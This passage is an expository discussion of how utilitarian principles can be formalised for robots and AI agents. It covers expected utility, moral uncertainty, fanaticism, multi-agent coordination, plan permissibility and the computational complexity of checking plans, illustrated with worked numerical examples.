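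Choosing the option most likely to be the best ignores how much better or worse the options are. A has no chance of being the best and B has an even chance, so this rule would have Jill choose B and risk John's life. Yet B is 10 points better than A if it is the cure and 190 points worse if it isn't. If q is the probability that B is the cure, the expected utility of B is 100q − 100(1 − q), which exceeds A's utility of 90 only when q is above 0.95.

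The probabilities can come from Jill's beliefs or from her evidence. Suppose she misreads a journal article and becomes 99 per cent sure that B is the cure, although the published evidence still supports even odds. By her own probabilities, B has an expected utility of 99 − 1 = 98, so she ought to prescribe it. By the probabilities that her evidence supports, she ought to prescribe A. Philosophers call verdicts based on beliefs subjective, those based on evidence prospective, and those based on the facts objective. Some think that only one of these gives the real "ought", while others accept several. Which sense we use affects how we judge a robot that acts on an overconfident estimate, because the robot does what it ought to do in the subjective sense but not in the prospective one.

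A utilitarian can keep both rules by using actual consequences as the criterion of rightness and expected utility as the decision procedure. On this view, Jill acts wrongly when she prescribes A, but she is not to blame. Other utilitarians make expected utility the criterion of rightness, so prescribing A is right. The Andersons' program Jeremy was close to the expected-utility rule because it multiplied each pleasure by its likelihood.

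Moving to expected utility also requires a decision about risk. Suppose a robot can either save 49 people for certain or take a gamble with an even chance of saving 100 people or nobody. If utility equals the number of people saved, the gamble has the higher expected utility, 50 compared with 49. If utility is the square root of that number, the certain rescue has the higher expected utility, 7 compared with 5. Both functions assign higher utility to saving more people, so they rank known outcomes in the same order, and the utilitarian principle for known outcomes can't settle which one to use. To maximise expected total welfare, a designer has to assume neutrality about risk, much as Harsanyi did.

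### Cake or death

Jill is unsure about the drugs but knows what is good for John, whereas a robot may also be unsure about what is good. Lindner and colleagues model this with a problem devised by Stuart Armstrong, in which a robot can bake a cake or kill three people and does not know whether cakes and deaths are good or bad. They give the robot four causal agency models, each with an initial probability of 0.25.

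| Model | Utility of baking | Utility of killing | At first | After praise for a cake | After a sanction for a death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Both bad | −1 | −3 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 2. Only cakes good | 1 | −3 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| 3. Only deaths good | −1 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 4. Both good | 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

The robot uses Bayes' theorem to learn from what people praise and sanction. It assumes that it will observe praise for a thing with probability 0.8 if the thing is good and 0.2 if it is not, and the reverse for sanctions. When someone praises a cake, the robot multiplies each model's prior probability, 0.25, by the probability of observing that praise if the model is true. This gives 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 for models 2 and 4, in which cake is good, and 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 for models 1 and 3, in which it is not. Dividing each product by the sum of all four,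 0.5, gives the new probabilities of 0.40 and 0.10. The robot then treats a sanction for a death in the same way.

The robot calculates its confidence that an act is permissible by adding the probabilities of the models in which the chosen principle permits that act. The utilitarian principle permits baking in models 1 and 2, where killing is worse, and killing in models 3 and 4. The robot's confidence that baking is permissible is therefore 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 at first. It stays at 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.50 after the praise and rises to 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80 after the sanction. Praise for a cake doesn't change this confidence because it only moves probability between models that assign the same utility to deaths. The utility of three deaths is three times as large in magnitude as that of a cake, so the deaths determine which act is better in every model.

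Lindner and colleagues give the numbers needed to calculate expected utilities but do not calculate them. After the praise, baking has an expected utility of −0.1 + 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.6, while killing has −0.3 − 1.2 + 0.3 + 1.2 = 0.

| | Confidence that baking is permissible | Expected utility of baking | Expected utility of killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| After praise for a cake | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0 |
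| After a sanction for a death | 0.80 | 0.6 | −1.8 |

A robot that maximised expected utility would thus bake the cake as soon as it heard the praise, even though it would still be equally confident that each of the two acts was permissible. Under the principle of double effect, the praise alone raises confidence that baking is permissible from 0.50 to 0.80. Lindner and colleagues infer that utilitarians should find the praise less informative than followers of double effect do, and suggest testing this on people. The prediction fits a utilitarian who wants to know whether baking is the best act, but not one who maximises expected utility, because the praise is enough for that person to choose baking.

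The sum of probabilities doesn't measure how much is at stake. In Jill's case, the modeller could write one model in which B is the cure and another in which C is. Her confidence that a drug is permissible would then be 0.5 for B, 0.5 for C and 0 for A. Those figures are accurate, since she can be certain that A isn't the best drug. Lindner and colleagues offer the sum only as a measure of how sure the robot is. But a designer who used it to choose the robot's acts would get the rule that risks John's life.

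The sum does have the advantage of never comparing utilities between models. Changing the unit in one model therefore doesn't affect the robot's confidence, but it can reverse a comparison of expected utilities. If the utilities in model 3 were multiplied by ten, the expected utilities after the praise would be −0.3 for baking and 2.7 for killing. The robot would kill three people because of a change of unit in a model with a probability of 0.10. Lindner and colleagues avoid this by using the same sizes, 1 and 3, in all four models. Where the models represent rival moral theories, there may be no fact about which sizes match, and some philosophers consider the problem insoluble.

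According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman are among those who deny that doubts about basic moral principles affect what an agent ought to do. In their view, Jill's ignorance about the drugs affects what she ought to do, but a robot's uncertainty about whether killing is bad would not make killing any more permissible. This view is difficult for a designer to apply because it requires knowing which principles are true.

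### Apples and holidays

Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) point out in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* that programmers have seldom dealt with uncertainty, and usually maximise expected utility when they do. They take up an objection from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who doubts that a single number can capture how good an outcome is. In his example, an agent can have an apple or toss a coin for a free holiday in Hawaii. The holiday is clearly worth more, but it is hard to say how much more, and a thousand apples may be no more tempting than a hundred.

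To compare expected utilities in this example, the agent only needs to know whether the holiday is worth more than two apples, not the exact ratio of their values. If it is, the toss is better. But if the chance of winning were one in ten thousand, the agent would have to know whether the holiday was worth more than ten thousand apples, and Hansson's objection would have some force.

Kolker and colleagues programmed Hansson's alternative and tried it on an imagined automated library. For each option, the program checks whether the agent could defend its choice in hindsight under every possible outcome, given what it knew at the time. The program recommends the toss because an agent that lost could answer that it had a good chance of something far better than an apple, while an agent that took the apple would have to admit to passing up that chance. If no option is defensible under every outcome,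 the program looks for the one that is most defensible in its most likely outcomes.

Hansson's method would presumably recommend drug A to Jill, because she could hardly defend having risked John's life for slightly clearer skin. The method removes the need for exact utilities, but an agent using it still has to weigh probabilities against stakes to judge whether a risk is too great for the benefit. The expected-utility formula expresses the same comparison in numbers.

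### Effects that nobody can foresee

Jill's choice has only a few possible results, and she can list them. James Lenman argued in 2000 that this is never true of the full consequences of an act. Small changes in what we do affect who meets whom and which children are born, and those children's acts have further effects for as long as there are people. Lenman thinks some of these effects grow, whereas the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart had suggested that they fade like ripples in a pond, so that we could neglect them. If Lenman is right, the foreseeable consequences are a small part of the total, and a utilitarian has almost no idea which acts are right.

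Uncertainty about consequences does not by itself establish this, because Jill is uncertain too and still knows what to do. In a 2016 reply, Hilary Greaves defends the natural answer that when the evidence is symmetrical, the unknown effects cancel out in expected utility. Suppose you can pick up a pen with either hand, and one choice will lead to more typhoons over the next thousand years, but you have no more reason to suspect the left hand than the right. If each has the same probability p of adding typhoons with a utility of −V, both expected utilities include the same term, −pV, so it doesn't affect the comparison however large V is. Lenman doubts that a lack of evidence justifies assigning equal probabilities, and principles that say it does are notoriously hard to state without contradiction.

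Greaves thinks other cases are harder. A health programme that saves children now may also change the size of later populations, and there may be serious evidence both that this will do good and that it will do harm, with no clear way to weigh the two. Suppose the foreseeable benefit is 10 and the long-run effect will be either 1,000,000 or −1,000,000. If d is the probability of the good effect minus the probability of the bad one, the expected utility is 10 + 1,000,000 × d. The programme is worth carrying out only if d is above −0.00001, but nobody can estimate the probabilities that precisely.

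Some philosophers represent such ignorance by a range of probabilities, much as Sen used a range of exchange rates between people. An option may then have the highest expected utility at one end of the range and the lowest at the other. One rule permits any option that is best at some point in the range, but it would permit nearly everything once long-run effects are included. More cautious rules give definite verdicts, though a person still has to supply the range.

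Modellers usually leave out remote effects, which amounts to assuming that they cancel. Greaves's argument supports that assumption for the two hands but not for the health programme. The problem may be slightly easier for a rule utilitarian, because the long-run effects of everyone following a policy are sometimes easier to predict than those of a single act.

### Tiny chances of vast outcomes

A different problem arises even when the probabilities are known exactly. Suppose an agent can save one person for certain, or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving ten trillion. The expected number of lives saved is 1 for the first option and 10 for the second, so the agent must let the one person die and will almost certainly save nobody. Because there is no limit to how many individuals a world could contain, a large enough number of lives at stake can make up for any probability, however small.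 Philosophers call the willingness to accept such gambles fanaticism.

The obvious remedy, ignoring probabilities below some cut-off such as one in a million, overlooks small risks that add up. If a delivery robot has a one-in-two-million chance of killing someone on each trip, a fleet that makes ten million trips will kill about five people, and the robots will have ignored the risk every time. The result also depends on how the modeller divides up the outcomes. A three-in-a-million risk of killing somebody is above the cut-off, but if the modeller enters it as separate risks to six people, each of one in two million, all six fall below it.

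A designer could instead cap utility. For example, saving n people could have a utility of n / (n + 100), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. Saving 9,900 people then has a utility of 0.99. A 99 per cent chance of saving everyone on Earth has an expected utility slightly below 0.99, because even saving everyone has a utility below 1. The agent would therefore save 9,900 people for certain rather than take a 99 per cent chance of saving billions. Each further life also counts for less under this function, as it does under the logarithmic curves that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to language models' choices.

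The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives arguments for and against accepting long odds. In an argument for accepting them, an agent can help a million people in one of two ways. The first option gives a benefit of 1 to one person chosen at random. The second has a one-in-a-million chance of giving everyone a benefit of 1.1, and otherwise gives nobody anything. Each person is equally likely to benefit under either option but would gain slightly more under the second, so the second is the better prospect for everyone. An agent that chooses the better prospect for everyone will therefore give up a sure benefit to one person for a tiny chance of a vast total benefit.

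One objection to this is a gamble with a ½ chance of saving 2 people, a ¼ chance of saving 4, a ⅛ chance of saving 8, and so on forever. Each term adds 1 to the expected number saved, so the total is infinite. Every actual result is finite, so an agent that maximised the expected number would rank it below the gamble. The agent would give up any result it had obtained to play again, and would accept a loss to avoid learning how the gamble had turned out. A program with a finite list of outcomes never faces this gamble, but it can still face the trillion-to-one choice, and a designer who finds the principle's answer to that choice unacceptable has to adopt one of the remedies despite its faults.

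### Horty's two definitions of a right act

Probabilities are harder to estimate when the result depends on what another agent does, particularly if each agent is trying to predict the other's choice. Horty, in *Perspectival Act Utilitarianism*, compares two definitions of a right act for such situations. He uses a logic of "seeing to it that", in which time branches and each action narrows the possible futures. He describes his agents as acting devices, such as robots, that choose simultaneously and independently.

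One definition uses dominance. Let S stand for any combination of choices by the other agents:

w′ weakly dominates w if and only if, for every S, every possible outcome of w′ with S is at least as good as every possible outcome of w with S

w′ strongly dominates w if w′ weakly dominates w but w does not weakly dominate w′. An act is right if no available act strongly dominates it. This definition uses no probabilities, because the agent rejects an act only when another act is at least as good whatever the other agents do.

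The rival definition, which Horty calls orthodox, takes the other agents' actual choices as given. An act is right if no alternative, combined with those choices, would have had a better outcome. The philosopher Howard Sobel defended this approach by arguing that the utilitarian principle does not determine which acts are right without an assumption about what the other agents will do.

For example, suppose a rescue robot can pull a trapped person out through a window by itself, or go to a heavy door with another trapped person behind it. The door opens only if a second robot goes there too, and the second robot's only alternative is to stay outside. Each rescue is worth 1. The window yields 1 whatever the second robot does, while the door yields 1 if the second robot comes and 0 if it doesn't, so going to the window strongly dominates going to the door. Now suppose both robots go to the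 door. The first robot acted wrongly by the dominance definition, because it relied on something it couldn't control, but rightly by the orthodox definition, since the window would have been no better.

Horty combines the two definitions in one theory by making an act's rightness depend on the moment from which one judges it. At or before the time of action, the other agents' choices are still open, and the theory gives the same results as the dominance definition. At later moments those choices are fixed, and it gives the same results as the orthodox definition. An inspector who reviews the rescue the next day can therefore accept both that the robot's act was right in light of what happened and that it was wrong when the robot set off.

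In *Algorithmic Ethics*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) apply Horty's dominance logic to self-driving cars. They wrote a program that checks whether a car's controller has a given obligation. They also used the logic to formalize part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules proposed by Intel, and showed that the rules allow a car to help bring about an accident, which suggests that the rules need refining.

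Dominance is a weak test, however. None of Jill's three drugs dominates another, because B and C each have one outcome better than A's and one far worse. All three therefore count as right. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, address this by adding the agent's beliefs to the logic as probabilities. In their example, a patient needs urgent surgery, but the anaesthetic is deadly unless he has fasted for eight hours. Because of a mistake on his chart, the anaesthetist does not know that he ate an hour before admission. She gives him the anaesthetic and he dies.

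Their logic has three kinds of "ought". The first depends on the facts, and in this sense she ought to withhold the anaesthetic. The second depends on what she knows, and compares acts by dominance across every situation that she can't tell apart from the real one. Since she can't distinguish a patient who has fasted from one whose chart is wrong, neither giving nor withholding the anaesthetic dominates. The third depends on what she believes, and compares acts by expected utility. She is certain that the patient has fasted, so in this sense she ought to give the anaesthetic, which explains why we would excuse her.

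### Two robots and two doors

Agents can also produce a poor result when all of them have true beliefs. Suppose ten people are trapped behind door A and six behind door B. Each door is so heavy that it takes two robots to open it, and there is time to open only one. The robots can't communicate. These totals count the people saved:

| | Second robot at A | Second robot at B |
|---|---|---|
| First robot at A | 10 | 0 |
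| First robot at B | 0 | 6 |

If both robots go to B, each satisfies the orthodox version of the utilitarian principle, because either one would have lowered the total from 6 to 0 by going to A alone. But the pair does not satisfy it, because together they could have gone to A and saved 10. Allan Gibbard described a case of this form in 1965, and Donald Regan examined it at length in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), where the two agents, Whiff and Poof, decide whether to push buttons.

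The dominance definition gives even less guidance here. For each robot, A is better if the other goes to A, and B is better if the other goes to B, so either choice is right. One robot can go to A and the other to B, each acting rightly, and neither gets out. Under the orthodox definition, neither robot acts rightly in that case, since either would have done better by joining the other.

Expected utility helps only if the robots have suitable beliefs. Let p be the probability that the other robot goes to A. Going to A has an expected utility of 10p and going to B has 6(1 − p), so A is better when p is above 0.375. Robots with no idea what to expect might set p at 0.5, and both would go to A. But if past rescues have led each robot to put the probability of the other going to B at 0.8, the expected utilities are 2 for A and 4.8 for B. Both go to B, which confirms their expectations for next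 time. The same happens in HERA if the modeller enters "the other robot goes to B" as a background fact in each robot's model. Each robot is then obliged to go to B, and both entries are true.

Nair (2021), in *Deontic Logic and Ethics*, discusses a similar case by Felix Pinkert. Ann and Ben own factories on opposite banks of a river. Each employs 100 people, and a downstream community of 100 people lives by fishing. Pollution from one factory is enough to kill all the fish, and a factory that produces cleanly while the other pollutes goes out of business. If both factories pollute, 200 people keep their livelihoods. If both produce cleanly, all 300 people keep them, and if only one produces cleanly, 100 people do.

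Suppose Ann and Ben both pollute. Whether Ann acts rightly depends on what Ben would have done if she had produced cleanly. If he would have done the same, she could have raised the total from 200 to 300, so she was wrong to pollute. Pinkert therefore specifies that each would have polluted whatever the other did. Each one's refusal to cooperate then makes it right for the other to pollute.

### Regan's diagnosis and remedy

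Fred Feldman gave the name "Principle of Moral Harmony" to the idea that a group does as well as it can when all its members do what they ought. Nair observes that it is not obvious whether utilitarianism conflicts with this principle, because, as Regan pointed out, every member of a group satisfies the utilitarian rule whenever the group produces the best outcome open to it. The robots at door A both act rightly, for example. But the robots at door B also act rightly without producing the best outcome, so universal obedience to the rule permits that outcome but does not guarantee it.

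According to Regan, the rule fails because it compares one agent's options while holding everyone else's behaviour fixed, so it never compares "both at A" with "both at B". Changing the rule for individual acts won't help. Any acceptable rule should require a robot to go wherever the other is certain to be, because that is the only way to save anyone. Two robots at B therefore both satisfy the rule, whatever else it contains.

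He concluded that a better theory has to cover how agents decide as well as what they do. Under his proposal, co-operative utilitarianism, each agent should cooperate with whoever else is willing, to produce the best outcome possible given how the others behave. An agent first has to be ready to cooperate and find out who else is. The cooperators then work out the best joint plan, taking everyone else's behaviour as given, and each do their part. If both robots are cooperators and recognise this about each other, the best plan is for both to go to A. If the second robot is an old machine that always goes to B, the first joins it there.

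Some utilitarians would accept this as useful advice but maintain that the act-utilitarian standard still determines what is right. Hayward (2023), in *Doing Our “Best”?*, rejects that reply. He argues that agents who think of their options collectively can make better outcomes available than strict act utilitarians can, so even someone with purely utilitarian premises should not treat act utilitarianism as a complete account of moral reasons. The two-door example partly supports him, because the robots at B have made no error by the act-utilitarian standard, and following it more accurately would not get them to A.

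Regan's procedure requires agents to recognise correctly who is a cooperator. A robot that goes to A because it wrongly takes the other for a cooperator saves nobody, whereas it could have saved six by going to B. It therefore needs grounds for relying on the other. Bentzen (2011) extended Horty's logic to situations of trust, in which an agent may rationally do more than the dominance test alone would support. There can also be more than one best plan. With ten people behind each door, two robots that recognise each other as cooperators still need a convention or a signal to choose the same door.

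Designers of machines can sometimes avoid these problems. Two copies of the same program with the same information will make the same choice, which leaves only the outcomes worth 10 and 6. If a single program controls both robots, there is one agent with four options, and the ordinary utilitarian principle requires it to send both robots to A.

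## Whole plans and the cost of finding the maximum

An agent acting alone can face a problem much like that of the two robots at the doors, because the value of one step often depends on the steps that follow. Suppose the smart home had to choose its response to the fire one step at a time. Turning on the lights totals −1 by itself and leaving them off totals 0, so under the utilitarian principle the home must leave them off. The house stays dark and nobody can find the way out, although turning on the lights and then evacuating would have totalled 9.

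In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner and colleagues point out that a rule that judges each step in isolation forbids every temporary loss, however much good depends on it. They therefore apply the utilitarian principle to the plan as a whole.

### Judging a plan by where it ends

Planning software works with a list of variables, each of which has finitely many possible values. The lever in the trolley case, for example, points left or right. An action has a precondition, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects that change some of the variables. Other events happen by themselves at fixed times, such as the trolley's advance. The modeller also enters a starting state, a goal, and a utility for each fact. The utility u(s) of a state s is the sum of the utilities of the facts that hold in it. In 2019 Lindner and colleagues defined the utilitarian principle for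 plans as follows:

a plan is permissible if and only if u(its final state) ≥ u(s′) for every reachable state s′

In the trolley case, pulling the lever still has a value of 4 and doing nothing has a value of −4. But the starting state, with all six people alive, has a value of 6. If the agent could count the starting state as an end state, that state would have a higher value than both outcomes, and the rule would forbid everything. The formalism prevents this by adding empty actions to a short plan until the last scheduled event has happened.

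Because only the final state counts, a plan's total can leave out harm done along the way. Suppose a robot can take Mr. Smith to the pharmacy by a smooth path or by a bumpy one that hurts his back for ten minutes. If he is comfortable again when he arrives, both plans end in the same state and tie. Similarly, taking him to a concert and back to his armchair adds nothing to the total, even if he enjoys the music.

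Lindner and colleagues leave it to the modeller to keep a record of such things. The modeller can add a fact, such as "Mr. Smith has been in pain", that becomes true when the harm occurs and stays true. Giving this fact a utility of −2 would make the smooth path better. But a fact that is already true cannot become true again, so a second painful trip would not lower the plan's utility any further. The modeller would instead need a variable that counts the minutes of pain. A hedonist has to keep such records for nearly everything, since most pleasures and pains are over by the time a plan ends. Oesterheld's total avoids this problem because it adds up welfare at every time step.

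The definition also compares the final state with states that have nothing to do with the agent's task. Suppose Mr. Smith sends the robot for a newspaper, which is worth 1. On the way it could help a neighbour who has fallen, which is worth 10, but the shop would then close before the robot got there. The principle forbids fetching the newspaper, even though doing so achieves the goal.

This task has no permissible plan, because Lindner and colleagues define a plan as a series of actions that achieves the goal, and helping the neighbour does not achieve it. When HERA compared a finite list of actions, at least one was always permissible. Likewise, one of the reachable states always has the highest total, but the robot may not have achieved its goal in that state.

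A utilitarian will hardly object to helping the neighbour, but it is harder to accept that the robot is not allowed to fetch a newspaper whenever it could do more good by walking to the hospital. In practice, the modeller determines how demanding the rule is by choosing what to include in the model. If the model contains no neighbour and no hospital, the robot may fetch the newspaper.

### When the agent will not finish the plan

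The plan-based definition includes every state the agent can reach, even if the agent would not carry on after the first step. Philosophers disagree about whether that is the right comparison. Cohen and Timmerman illustrate the dispute in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism* with the case of Alice, whose ex-partner has invited her to a wedding. If she accepts and stays sober, the total is 20. If she accepts and drinks, it is −20, and if she declines and works on a paper at home, it is 15. Alice can stay sober, but if she accepts, she will in fact drink, whatever she decides today.

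Possibilists think Alice ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best series of acts she can perform. Actualists think she ought to decline, because declining would lead to an outcome with a value of 15 and accepting would lead to one with a value of −20. The two sides disagree about whether her later failure should affect what she ought to do now, even if they agree about what she is able to do.

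The definition for plans gives the possibilist answer, since the state worth 20 is reachable. A modeller who prefers the actualist answer can keep the same formula but model Alice's drinking as an event outside her control that happens once she is at the wedding. She then can't reach the state in which she attends sober, so declining is best.

The dispute grew out of Hector-Neri Castañeda's 1968 argument that utilitarianism contradicts itself, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019). Suppose a teacher does the most good by opening the window and shutting the door. If he ought to do both, he ought to do each. But under utilitarianism, opening the window must then do more good than any alternative, including shutting the door, and shutting the door must do more good than opening the window.

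Lars Bergström replied that the two acts are not alternatives, because the teacher can do both. Dag Prawitz and Fred Westphal proposed judging each act, at its own time, by whether it belongs to the best series. Lindner and colleagues later did much the same for machines. Harold Zellner then pointed out that the first act of the best series may not do the most good if the agent would not go on to the second, as in Alice's case.

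According to Nair, standard consequentialism implies the actualist verdict that Alice ought not to accept, because it compares what would happen if she accepted with what would happen if she didn't. But it also implies that she ought to accept and stay sober, since that combination would lead to 20. Actualists therefore have to give up the principle that if you ought to do something, you ought to do whatever it involves.

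This looks especially awkward for Jackson and Pargetter (1986), who hold in *Oughts, options, and actualism* that no ethical theory should make it impossible for someone to do everything they ought. In their example, Professor Procrastinate could agree to review a paper and then write the review, but if he agreed, he would not write it. Their answer, quoted in the blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), is that if Procrastinate did agree and write the review, it would no longer be true that he would fail to write it after agreeing, so he would have had no duty to refuse. On this view, he can do everything he ought, although he cannot satisfy all his present obligations together.

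Possibilism also has an awkward result, because Alice reaches the worst outcome if she accepts, as possibilists say she should. They usually reply that she has an unconditional duty to accept and stay sober, and a conditional duty to decline, given that she will drink. A friend who knows her may still advise her to decline. Fred Feldman compares this to the case of a child who always does the opposite of what we tell him. If hundreds of lives depended on the child turning right, we should not tell him to turn right, even though he ought to.

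Timmerman and Cohen object that actualism lets people avoid obligations. Alice, for example, gets out of a duty to attend only because she would behave badly if she went. In a later paper, *Moral Obligations* (2016), they defend hybrid views with two moral "oughts", which they think keep the benefits of both actualism and possibilism.

Securitists instead consider only what the agent can make sure of now. Cohen and Timmerman's *Probabilism* explains that a series of acts is "securable" if the agent can form an intention now that would lead her to carry it out. No intention Alice forms today would keep her sober, so she should decline. If a firm resolution would work, she should make it and accept.

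This test is fairly easy to apply to a machine. Suppose a care robot can promise to bring Mr. Smith his pills at six, but its scheduler will send it to the laundry at that time. If the robot can reserve the six o'clock slot when it makes the promise, it can secure the whole plan. Otherwise it should tell him to ask somebody else. An engineer who can rewrite the scheduler has a better option that the robot lacks.

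### How hard it is to check a plan

Even an agent that always finishes its plans has to find out whether it can reach a better state. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) introduces this difficulty with the example of a salad bar. If you taste each of 1,000 ingredients and take all the ones you like, you need 1,000 tastings, but you may end up with sun-dried tomatoes on pineapple. The value of the ingredients depends on how they are combined, and you have scored them separately, as the smart home did with its lights.

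To be sure of the best salad, you have to consider every combination. Thirty ingredients make 2³⁰ − 1 = 1,073,741,823 salads, or about 34 years' work at one a second. At a billion a second, 50 ingredients would take 13 days and 60 would take about 37 years. (Stenseke prints 37 billion years for the last figure, which is a slip.)

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of its size n, such as n² or n³. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems of this kind. Tasting each ingredient once meets this standard, but trying every combination does not, because each new ingredient doubles the number of combinations.

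Lindner and colleagues worked out how hard it is to decide whether a given plan is permissible under several principles.

| Principle | What the check may have to cover | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on intrinsically bad acts | each act in the plan | polynomial time (P) |
| Do-no-harm, double effect | every way of leaving out parts of the plan | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarian principle | every state the agent could reach | PSPACE-complete |

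To check a plan against a ban on bad acts, the program searches it for an act with negative utility. Do-no-harm and double effect depend on what the plan causes or uses as a means, so the program has to work out what would have happened without some of the plan's steps. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a program can check quickly. For do-no-harm, the proof that a plan is not permissible is a list of steps whose removal would prevent one of the harms. Finding that list may take a long time, since a plan with 30 steps has over a billion possible selections of steps.

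Under the utilitarian principle, a better plan would prove that a given plan is not the best, but the better plan may be far too long to write down. Moving 20 discs from one peg to another in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes over a million moves. A program can still follow such a plan with little memory, because it only has to remember the current state. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with an amount of memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long the program takes. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Nobody has proved that PSPACE contains problems outside P, but most computer scientists believe it does.

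In the first half of the proof, Lindner and colleagues show that limited memory is enough by describing a program that guesses a better state and then guesses a route to it one step at a time. Known theorems imply that a systematic search can replace the guessing without needing much more memory.

The proof that the problem is as hard as any in PSPACE turns an arbitrary planning puzzle into a moral one. Suppose a robot in a crowded warehouse may or may not be able to clear the exit by moving crates. There are also two buttons. The robot can press the first at any time, but the second works only once the exit is clear. Each pressed button is worth 1, and nothing else has any utility. The robot's goal is to press the first button, and its plan is to do only that, for a total of 1. If the crate puzzle has a solution, the robot could have pressed both buttons for a total of 2, so the plan is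 not permissible. Otherwise, it is permissible. A fast way to check plans would therefore also be a fast way to tell whether any given planning puzzle has a solution, a problem already known to be PSPACE-complete.

This worst-case result makes it very unlikely that any method stays fast on every planning task as the tasks grow, but it doesn't show how long the tasks in a care home take. Some checks are trivial, because no end state can be better than one in which every variable has its best possible value. In the trolley case, such a state would have a utility of 6 and the better plan reaches only 4, so the program has to compare end states, but there are only two. HERA's original models avoid the problem because they list every option, and the program only has to total the utility of each.

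The table also does not show that a robot with a ban on bad acts can plan easily, because the quick check applies only to a plan that has already been found. The robot still has to solve a planning problem to find a plan that achieves the goal without any bad act. If it gives up the search, it can do nothing, which is always permissible because an empty plan contains no bad acts. A utilitarian robot that gives up may be doing something forbidden.

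Stenseke extends the analysis to problems from consequentialism, duty-based ethics and virtue ethics, and finds that most of them are intractable in every category he considers. He concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. That is plausible if a perfect machine must solve every case exactly and in a reasonable time, but a very good one could still be possible. Many problems with no fast exact method have a fast approximate one that guarantees a result within some distance of the best. He also proposes a "Moral Tractability Thesis" to bring findings about intractability into the study of human morality, since they may limit which problems we can reasonably expect a theory's followers to solve.

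Under the utilitarian principle, a robot may not carry out a plan worth 99 if the best plan is worth 100. A designer who lets it do so has replaced the principle with a form of satisficing.

### Looking less far or at fewer people

An agent with limited computing power also has to decide what to leave out of its model. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, describe this as a trade-off between breadth and depth. Breadth, b, is the number of individuals or groups in the model plus the number of connections between them. Depth, H, is the number of steps ahead that the agent considers. In their simplest cost model, an agent with a computing budget B has to satisfy

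αb + βbHᵖ ≤ B

where α is the cost of representing each item, β is the cost of simulating it, and p, which is at least 1, controls how steeply the cost rises with depth. Suppose α, β and p are all 1 and the budget is 120. With a breadth of 10 the agent can look 11 steps ahead, with 20 it can look 5 ahead, and with 40 only 2. Even this is optimistic, because the formula leaves out the cost of searching among alternative plans, which can grow exponentially.

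Kanwal and colleagues give the example of a moderator on a social network with two extremists, two moderates and one "connector" who links the groups. The moderator can sanction the extremists alone or the connector as well. Polarisation and disagreement lower welfare, so all the welfare totals are negative.

| Steps considered | Sanction nobody | Sanction the extremists | Sanction the connector too |
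|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.765 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −1.304 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −1.348 | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator that looks two steps ahead sanctions the connector, because this quickly stops polarisation from spreading. But the connector's resentment then spreads slowly through the whole network. In the long run, this choice is about 0.32 worse than the best option, a loss that Kanwal and colleagues call regret. Too little breadth can also rule out the best option, however far ahead the moderator looks. If the model groups the connector with the extremists, the moderator has to treat all three alike. Kanwal and colleagues chose the example's numbers, so it shows that a short horizon can reverse a verdict but not how often this happens.

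Kanwal and colleagues also interpret whole ethical theories as ways to allocate limited computation. In their account, act utilitarians model many people to a moderate depth, while followers of strict rules save effort by ruling out some plans in advance. They call these descriptions caricatures, and the one of rule-followers is the least convincing, because someone who refuses to kill an innocent person out of respect for that person's rights isn't trying to save computing time. The framework starts from something close to the utilitarian standard, since regret measures how far an agent falls short of the greatest sum of welfare over time. Even many utilitarians would object to this standard, because it discounts the future. At the rate in the example, welfare ten steps ahead counts for only about a third as much as welfare now.

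### Whether a fast machine should calculate

The philosopher R. Eugene Bales argued in 1971 that act utilitarianism can be true even if it gives little help to someone who has to decide in a hurry. By the same reasoning, none of these difficulties refutes the utilitarian principle as a criterion of rightness.

The complexity result weakens this defence somewhat, because it applies to checking a plan as well as choosing one. In the hardest cases, a robot would have to act on rules of thumb, and an inspector couldn't find out whether it had acted rightly even with much more time afterwards. Bales could reply that the plan was still right or wrong, but regulators could hardly hold a manufacturer to a standard that nobody can apply even in hindsight.

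R. M. Hare turned the distinction between criterion and procedure into an account of how people should think. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he separates an intuitive level, at which we follow fairly simple principles such as keeping promises, from a critical level, at which we use utilitarian reasoning to choose those principles and settle conflicts between them. He imagines an "archangel" with superhuman knowledge and powers of thought and no human weaknesses, who could do all its thinking at the critical level. He contrasts it with "proles", who can only follow principles, and he thinks ordinary people have something of both.

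A fast computer may seem close to an archangel when it has few options to compare, as the robot in the dayroom can total its three options without delaying anybody. Speed helps much less as options multiply. If one computer can search every combination of 30 yes-or-no choices, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 50 choices in the same time, because each extra choice doubles the work. In a self-driving ambulance, the patient also gets worse while the computer plans. Planning for another minute is then one of the options, and working out exactly how long to plan would itself take time.

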